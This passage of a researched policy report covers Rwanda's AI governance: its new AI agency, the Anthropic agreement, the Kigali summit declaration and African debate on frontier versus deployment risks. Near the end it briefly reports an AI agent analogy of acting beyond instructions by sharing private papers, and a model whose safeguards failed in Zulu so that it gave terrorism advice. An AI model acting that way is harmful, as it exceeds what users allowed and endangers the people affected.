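Rwanda was an obvious candidate for the last two. Ingabire welcomed the programme in the British announcement, but the UK named specific support only for Nigeria and Kenya. Nigeria was to get money for postgraduate research skills and local datasets, and Kenya was to get money to help innovators grow. The programme was still running in 2026 as a partnership between Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry. It is unclear how much of the money, if any, reached Rwanda.

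Other outside money for AI in Rwanda is easier to find. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub develops AI tools for health, education and farming. It has about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly $17 million) from partners including the Gates Foundation, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). Its projects include forecasting medical supplies and helping health workers diagnose problems in pregnancy.

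### The National AI Agency

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. It is the country's first institution devoted entirely to AI, and iAfrica reports that it takes over the work of an AI Office inside MINICT. Ingabire told The New Times that Rwanda's AI efforts were spread across several institutions, none of which had a single mandate to drive AI use nationally.

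The agency's mandate covers government services, research, skills, "ethics and safety", industry growth, commercialisation and international work. The phrase "ethics and safety" is broad, and the government has said little about what it means. Ingabire listed five problems for the agency to solve, none of them about safety: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment.

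C4IR Rwanda will continue alongside the agency. Ingabire described the centre as a place for policy innovation, regulatory experiments and the governance of new technologies, while the agency will concentrate on putting AI to use. If that division holds, the centre, where Rugege works, will continue to do much of the thinking about risk, and the agency will have most of the operational capacity.

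The published mandate does not mention model testing or incident handling. Model testing would mean checking what a system can do and how its safeguards fail. Incident handling would mean collecting reports of serious failures, investigating them and warning other users. The agency may still do some of this work. KT Press noted in June that the government had not released details of the agency's structure or operations.

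On 27 October, Kagame made the first appointments, naming chiefs of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. allAfrica's *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) reports that the operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the AI Scaling Hub and that the delivery chief, Jessica Ingabire, has a master's degree in technology and policy from MIT. Robert Kayinamura is chief of strategy and partnerships. None of the three titles refers to safety, which suggests that the emphasis will be elsewhere, although any of these officials could take it on.

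The agency's legal power is uncertain too. KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) says the agency will coordinate AI policy, regulation and innovation. Moses Mugisha, the law student leader, argues in allAfrica that its mandate seems to favour promotion over enforcement and that its authority to make companies comply is unclear. Both can be right, because an agency can coordinate other regulators without powers of its own.

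Mugisha gives the example of imported cars with self-driving hardware, which dealers in Rwanda already sell although nobody has certified the self-driving features for local use. If a driver switched them on and the car hit someone, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was liable. Mugisha wants an AI law that requires developers and deployers to assess risks continuously and gives the agency power to enforce it. This would do more for safety in Rwanda than trying to copy the British or American institutes, because most of the systems that could hurt people there come from abroad.

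The government is trying to train the staff that even a modest testing team would need. In July 2026, the cabinet approved the Rwanda Institute of Computing, a part of the University of Rwanda that will offer advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity. KT Press reported that it was due to open that September, so it will not produce graduates for some time.

Local debate over the agency is mostly about whether it will deliver economic benefits. In *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), an editorial carried by allAfrica, The New Times called for a clear mandate, measurable goals and adequate funding, and proposed judging the agency by what farmers, patients, businesses and young workers gain from it. These are sensible tests for a development agency, but it could pass all of them without examining any AI models.

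### The agreement with Anthropic

On 17 February 2026, during the week of the New Delhi summit, the Rwandan government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American frontier developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls it its first such government agreement in Africa to cover several sectors.

The agreement has three parts. Anthropic will support Rwanda's health goals, including eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and maternal deaths. Government software teams will get Claude, the coding tool Claude Code, training and credits for building their own applications. The third part formalises a 2025 education deal, with 2,000 Claude Pro licences for Rwandan educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

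The published accounts contain little about safety terms. In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation refers to responsible, human-centred AI and to tools that teachers and officials can use safely. The New Times reports that the memorandum strengthens safeguards on safety, data protection and ethical use, but it is not clear what those safeguards are. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic mentions tests in Kinyarwanda, a duty to report incidents or access for Rwandan evaluators. The memorandum itself may contain more than the announcements do.

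If the memorandum lacks these terms, Rwanda missed an opportunity. The Seoul Ministerial Statement cannot compel a developer to answer Rwanda's questions, but the government can require answers as a condition of using the developer's model in schools and health services. Rwanda could still ask for such terms when it agrees individual projects under the memorandum or when the three-year term ends.

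### How much say African governments had

African governments attended the first summit but had no visible part in setting its agenda. The UK organised the first day at Bletchley around eight roundtables, none of them chaired by someone from an African government or institution. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) lists the chairs as ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK; Britain's chief scientific adviser; a Chinese academic; and three people from American universities and policy organisations.

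The discussions did touch on African concerns. Participants in one roundtable saw a particular need to build capacity across governments, and those in another called for "geographical and linguistic inclusion". The summaries do not attribute remarks to individuals, so it is impossible to tell whether Ingabire or anyone else from Africa raised these points. African governments nominate reviewers for the scientific report, but no one who wrote the 2026 edition lists an affiliation with an African institution.

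The criticism applies less to later events. Rwanda joined ministers and developers at the Seoul summit. The Paris and New Delhi summits gave far more attention to access and development, as African governments wanted, although France and India had their own reasons for the change. Kenya's membership of the safety network also shows that an African government could join the technical work early. Rwanda now has an agency whose mandate includes safety, and it could put that agency forward if it wants to join too.

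## The case Rwanda makes for Africa

Since 2023, Rwanda's leaders have argued abroad that Africans should build AI as well as buy it, that governments and companies should invest in the means to do so, and that Rwanda is a good place to start. They have said much less about the dangers of frontier AI, although their government endorsed two summit texts on the subject.

### From consumers to producers

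Paula Ingabire made an early version of the argument during the Bletchley summit. In the UK government's announcement of the AI for Development programme on 1 November 2023, she said Africa had fallen behind in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked "local production and value addition capacity". She wanted African countries to become "producers, not just consumers" of AI, with Rwanda as the "proof of concept hub" from which Africans would produce for the continent.

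At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, she was more worried. "If we are not careful, AI will exacerbate the digital divide," she told a panel (allAfrica, 2025). She wanted wider access to computing power and models, more skilled people, and affordable phones and laptops. She also argued that governments should experiment with AI in public services while they regulate it, because officials who have used the technology will write better rules.

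Three weeks later, Rwanda's minister, Ingabire, spoke at the Paris summit on a panel with ministers from Nigeria, Togo and Ghana. The New Times (2025) reported her examples. Satellite images and soil data could give farmers early warnings, but the warnings had to be "in a language that they understand". A tool for community health workers could reduce the number of referrals a patient needs before reaching a main hospital. Startups working with the government had raised the accuracy of a Kinyarwanda language model from about 16 per cent to about 86 per cent in eight months.

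That is a large improvement, but The New Times gives no details of the test. An 86 per cent score would mean roughly one wrong answer in seven, which might be good enough for a weather alert but probably not for medical advice.

Together with a speech that President Paul Kagame gave in Kigali that April, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Africa gained too little from earlier technologies because it did not produce them.
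2. AI will widen the gap again unless Africans get computing power, models, data and training.
3. AI has to work in local languages and suit local services, so African developers have useful work to do even if they never build a frontier model.
4. African markets and rules are too fragmented for a company to grow easily across borders.

The conclusion is that African governments should invest in these foundations together, with help from companies and foreign partners.

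The third premise is the strongest, because a farmer who cannot understand a warning cannot act on it. The first is more doubtful. Africans have gained a great deal from mobile phones, for example, while making very few. Ingabire's case is stronger if "producing" includes adapting other people's models, which costs far less than training a frontier model.

Even adapting an AI model takes specialists, and Rwanda has few of them. Carl Mabuka, a columnist for The New Times, wrote in a June 2026 piece carried by allAfrica that he had needed someone to fine-tune a model to sound natural in Kinyarwanda. He could name only two people in Kigali able to do it, and neither was free for the rest of that year. This is one person's experience, but it fits the government's emphasis on skills. In Paris, Ingabire said talent was "maybe 60 per cent" of the focus of Rwanda's policy and strategy.

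She does not think a small country should wait for larger ones. CAJ News Africa's *Rwanda lauds Africa's progress in bridging global AI gaps* (2025) quotes her on an AI playbook that Rwanda produced with Singapore for small states, and that other governments have used in writing their strategies. Rwanda's cabinet had also just adopted a policy to help public institutions share data, which she hoped would be used to develop AI.

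### How little of it concerns frontier risk

Ingabire does not mention AI-assisted weapons, models that escape human control, or thresholds for severe risk in any of these statements. She did say at Davos that addressing AI's risks and putting safeguards in place would require regional and global cooperation, but allAfrica's report does not record which risks she meant.

Kagame came a little closer in Kigali, where he acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about AI, especially over privacy and safety, according to the text on his website. He also warned that "terrible things" might happen if AI were allowed to drive politics and diplomacy. He may have meant disinformation or leaders handing decisions to machines, both of which would be serious concerns, but he did not elaborate.

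Innocent Bagamba Muhizi, Rwanda's high commissioner to Singapore, wrote about risk more directly with the technology executive Hinsley Njila in GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind. It's being misread*. They argue that the decisive question is whose languages, institutions and economies AI systems can understand, rather than who owns the largest models. This is a kind of safety argument, since a system that misreads people can hurt them, but it doesn't address what a very capable model might do even if it understands people well.

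The pattern extends beyond Rwanda. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union. They rated Rwanda's statements high on development and medium on safety, between Ethiopia's low safety rating and Morocco's high one. The medium rating fits the near-silence on frontier risk, because almost all the safety talk they found was about nearer-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. Their sample is small and they rated it by judgement, so the exact ratings matter less than the consistent gap.

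### The Kigali summit

Rwanda brought its case to the summit series by hosting its own meeting. C4IR Rwanda helped curate an "Africa AI Village" at the Paris summit, according to the consultancy Dalberg (2025). The Paris Statement listed the Kigali summit among the next milestones. MINICT and C4IR Rwanda then held that meeting, the Global AI Summit on Africa, with the World Economic Forum on 3 and 4 April 2025, and more than 1,000 people attended. Its theme was Africa's "demographic dividend", the economic gain a country can make when a large share of its people are of working age.

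Kagame warned against Africa "once again playing catch-up". He wanted investment in internet and power, a trained workforce, and continental integration. Ochieng (2025), in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, also quotes him as saying that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player". This quote is not in the speech on Kagame's website, so it may be a paraphrase, though it matches his argument.

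Safety was on the programme. Jennifer Louie, the United Nations Development Programme's AI safety specialist, spoke at one session, and a panel discussed an African AI safety institute, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025). The summit's declaration did not include the institute.

### What the Africa Declaration contains

The New Times reported that Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda presented the Africa Declaration at the end of the summit. The full text is in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its preamble refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Only three African states had attended Bletchley, which means many governments were acknowledging the results of meetings they had not attended.

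The declaration takes little from the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It does not use the words "frontier" or "safety". One guiding principle calls for safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, ethics, transparency and explainability. Governments promise to teach citizens about AI's risks and benefits, and they want the proposed fund to create a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy. The declaration does not mention testing models, reporting incidents or questioning developers, though these would have followed naturally from the Seoul statement.

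The language on development is firmer than in most of the summit texts. Governments say they "shall" set up continent-wide AI education, open datasets, regional data centres and hubs for growing companies. They also promise an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic, ten months later, shows how hard that approach is to follow when no African company offers a comparable model.

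The declaration proposes three new bodies:

| Body | Purpose | Details in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | Pay for infrastructure, companies, skills and research | $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources |
| African AI Scientific Panel | Promote research on risks, opportunities and economic effects | Experts from Africa and the diaspora |
| Africa AI Council | Shape Africa's position in the global AI economy | Under the steering committee of Smart Africa, the continental digital alliance |

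The text says the fund "will be established" but names no contributors and sets no deadline. Rugege described it more cautiously as an ambition to raise the money. By Dalberg's figures, African AI startups received $220 million in 2023, so the target is about 270 times that amount.

Exactly how governments signed is also unclear. AI Expo Africa's copy, which credits C4IR Rwanda, lists 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are the only African UN members missing. Congo was then accusing Rwanda of backing rebels who had seized cities in eastern Congo, which may explain its absence. The text refers to "undersigned ministers and officials", but the list names only countries and organisations, and The New Times described an announcement without mentioning a signing. The list is good evidence of broad support but weaker evidence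 that a minister from each of the 52 countries signed in Kigali.

### What has been delivered

The Africa AI Council is the clearest result. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, has unveiled the first council, according to The Herald's *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council*. It is meant to recommend practical ways to make AI accessible, responsible and useful to Africans.

The Africa AI Council first met in person in Barcelona in early March 2026, during the mobile industry's annual congress. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) lists progress in three broad areas (coordinating policy, building skills and forming partnerships) but gives no decisions, budget or dates.

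There is no public sign that the $60 billion fund has any money or that the scientific panel has any members. Governments may be negotiating privately, and 20 months is a short time to raise such a sum. Still, Rugege had asked the summit to make sure participants would be "reporting on progress" when they next met, and so far they have mostly meetings and little infrastructure to report.

Rwanda itself has made more progress. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* recounts that policymakers announced the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub at the Kigali summit, and the hub now has funding and projects. This promise was much easier to keep because one government and a few donors could set up the hub without the agreement of 52 countries.

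### Geneva and the question of sovereignty

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026). Ingabire attended the opening. The Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Rwanda Participates in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions responsible governance and inclusive growth but no specific Rwandan proposal.

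Other developing countries were more pointed. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect developing countries' circumstances. A Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Rwanda could have made either point from its own experience at the summits.

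At the AI for Good summit on 8 July, Kagame said that for AI to serve humanity "we must get it right in Africa and everywhere else", as allAfrica reported. He argued that Africa would have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce by 2050, and called investment in its young developers a "win-win".

He then helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which he co-chairs. His model is the Broadband Commission, which he has co-chaired for 16 years and credits with helping to connect every continent. He said in remarks carried by allAfrica that neither governments nor companies could deliver alone. The comparison suits the spread of AI tools better than AI safety. Telecoms companies wanted more customers, so their interests mostly coincided with the public's, whereas an AI developer may have commercial reasons to resist an outside test or a delayed release.

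The new commission's members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, companies whose chips, cloud services and models Africa depends on. ITWeb Africa's *Kagame co-chairs global AI commission* (2026) names closing the digital gap as a main priority. The organisers describe the commission as open to civil society, but DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) found that it had no civil society representatives and that its relationship with the UN's scientific panel on AI was unclear. Without critics among its members, the commission will probably find it easier to agree on access than on what companies owe the people who use their systems.

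Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva has argued in terms of sovereignty. In September 2026 he proposed three tests of whether a country participates in the AI economy or is only a market for it (Whitehead, 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). He probably spoke at a business forum scheduled for New York on 20 and 21 September (UN Global Compact, 2026, *Unstoppable Africa 2026*), because iAfrica tagged Whitehead's article with the forum's name. At a financial technology forum in Kigali the same year, he said African countries must control the digital infrastructure behind their financial systems (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Digital Sovereignty*).

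Ingabire drew the same contrast between market and participant in 2023, in slightly different words. The standard it sets is economic, and a country could meet it by selling AI services while having no means of checking the models those services run on.

### Do frontier risks distract from Africa's needs?

Some African researchers think Rwanda's leaders are right to talk mainly about things other than model risks. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help make a weapon, from deployment risks, which arise where people use it. For example, a credit-scoring system might exclude informal workers, or a welfare system might leave people no way to appeal. Orembo considers model risks legitimate but thinks international bodies increasingly measure them at the expense of deployment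 risks.

Her best example is medical translation. The UN's scientific panel found that AI systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every biological weapons test and still make that mistake in a clinic, because the testers never tested it in the patient's language.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They warn that focusing on technical safety may lead governments to overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more exposed. They cite existing harms, including AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election and voice cloning in mobile-money fraud. Only 26.8 per cent of the countries they examined showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. With so little capacity, assigning officials to distant risks leaves fewer to work on present ones.

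There is also a political reason to start with nearer problems. Anthonio Oladimeji, who has discussed AI with Nigerian officials, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that existential risk sounds to them like "someone else's problem", while economic sovereignty gets their attention immediately. Rwanda's choice of language may therefore be good politics as well as a statement of its priorities.

Other African researchers think this leaves out too much. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) is about systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. It describes six dangers for countries that do not build them: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination and catastrophe from systems that people cannot align with human values.

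Kagame's argument centres on Africa's growing workforce, which he treats as the continent's great advantage. Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could remove much of the value of inexpensive labour. Companies in rich countries that now send IT support or telemarketing abroad could bring the work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to factory jobs. In that case, training more people would help much less than Kagame expects. Whether he is right depends partly on how capable frontier models become, so Rwanda needs a view about them even to make its case on development.

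*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) adds that frontier risks may do more damage in Africa because countries there have less capacity to respond. It notes that OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. This example weakens the division between present harms and frontier risks, since the dangerous knowledge came from the model and the safeguard failed in an African language.

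Better access would not solve that problem or remove the cross-border risks that the Bletchley Declaration describes. Good security tools would help a Rwandan bank defend against a cyberattack, but the bank would also need warning of what the newest models can do.

A country that relies on American models can also lose access to them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). They returned on 1 July. Rwanda had signed its agreement with Anthropic four months earlier. It is not known whether the withdrawal interrupted any work in Kigali, but it showed that the US government could cut off access to a model at short notice. This supports Rwanda's case for local capacity, especially for models that Rwandans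 can download and run themselves, although nobody can recall a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Some Rwandans are already asking about control of AI. In October 2026, in another column carried by allAfrica, Mabuka compared OpenAI's test agents, which act on a user's behalf, to a new house help who finds the neighbour's spare key and shares his private papers on the estate's WhatsApp group. Nobody told her to, and she meant to be useful. Mabuka asked who ultimately controls the tools that Rwandans use, a question much closer to the Bletchley agenda than anything in the ministers' speeches.

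The two groups of researchers disagree more about emphasis than about what to do. Orembo wants a regional safety institute working through the African Union. Segun and colleagues also want an African institute, with tests in at least 25 African languages. Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council to convene an expert group on safety and then set up a permanent task force. Researchers have started without waiting for governments. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched an African hub on AI safety in September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025).

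A shared body would suit Rwanda, which would struggle to test frontier models alone. Kagame is unusually well placed to propose one because he chairs the board of the alliance that runs the Africa AI Council. The published outcomes of the council's Barcelona meeting do not mention a safety task force.
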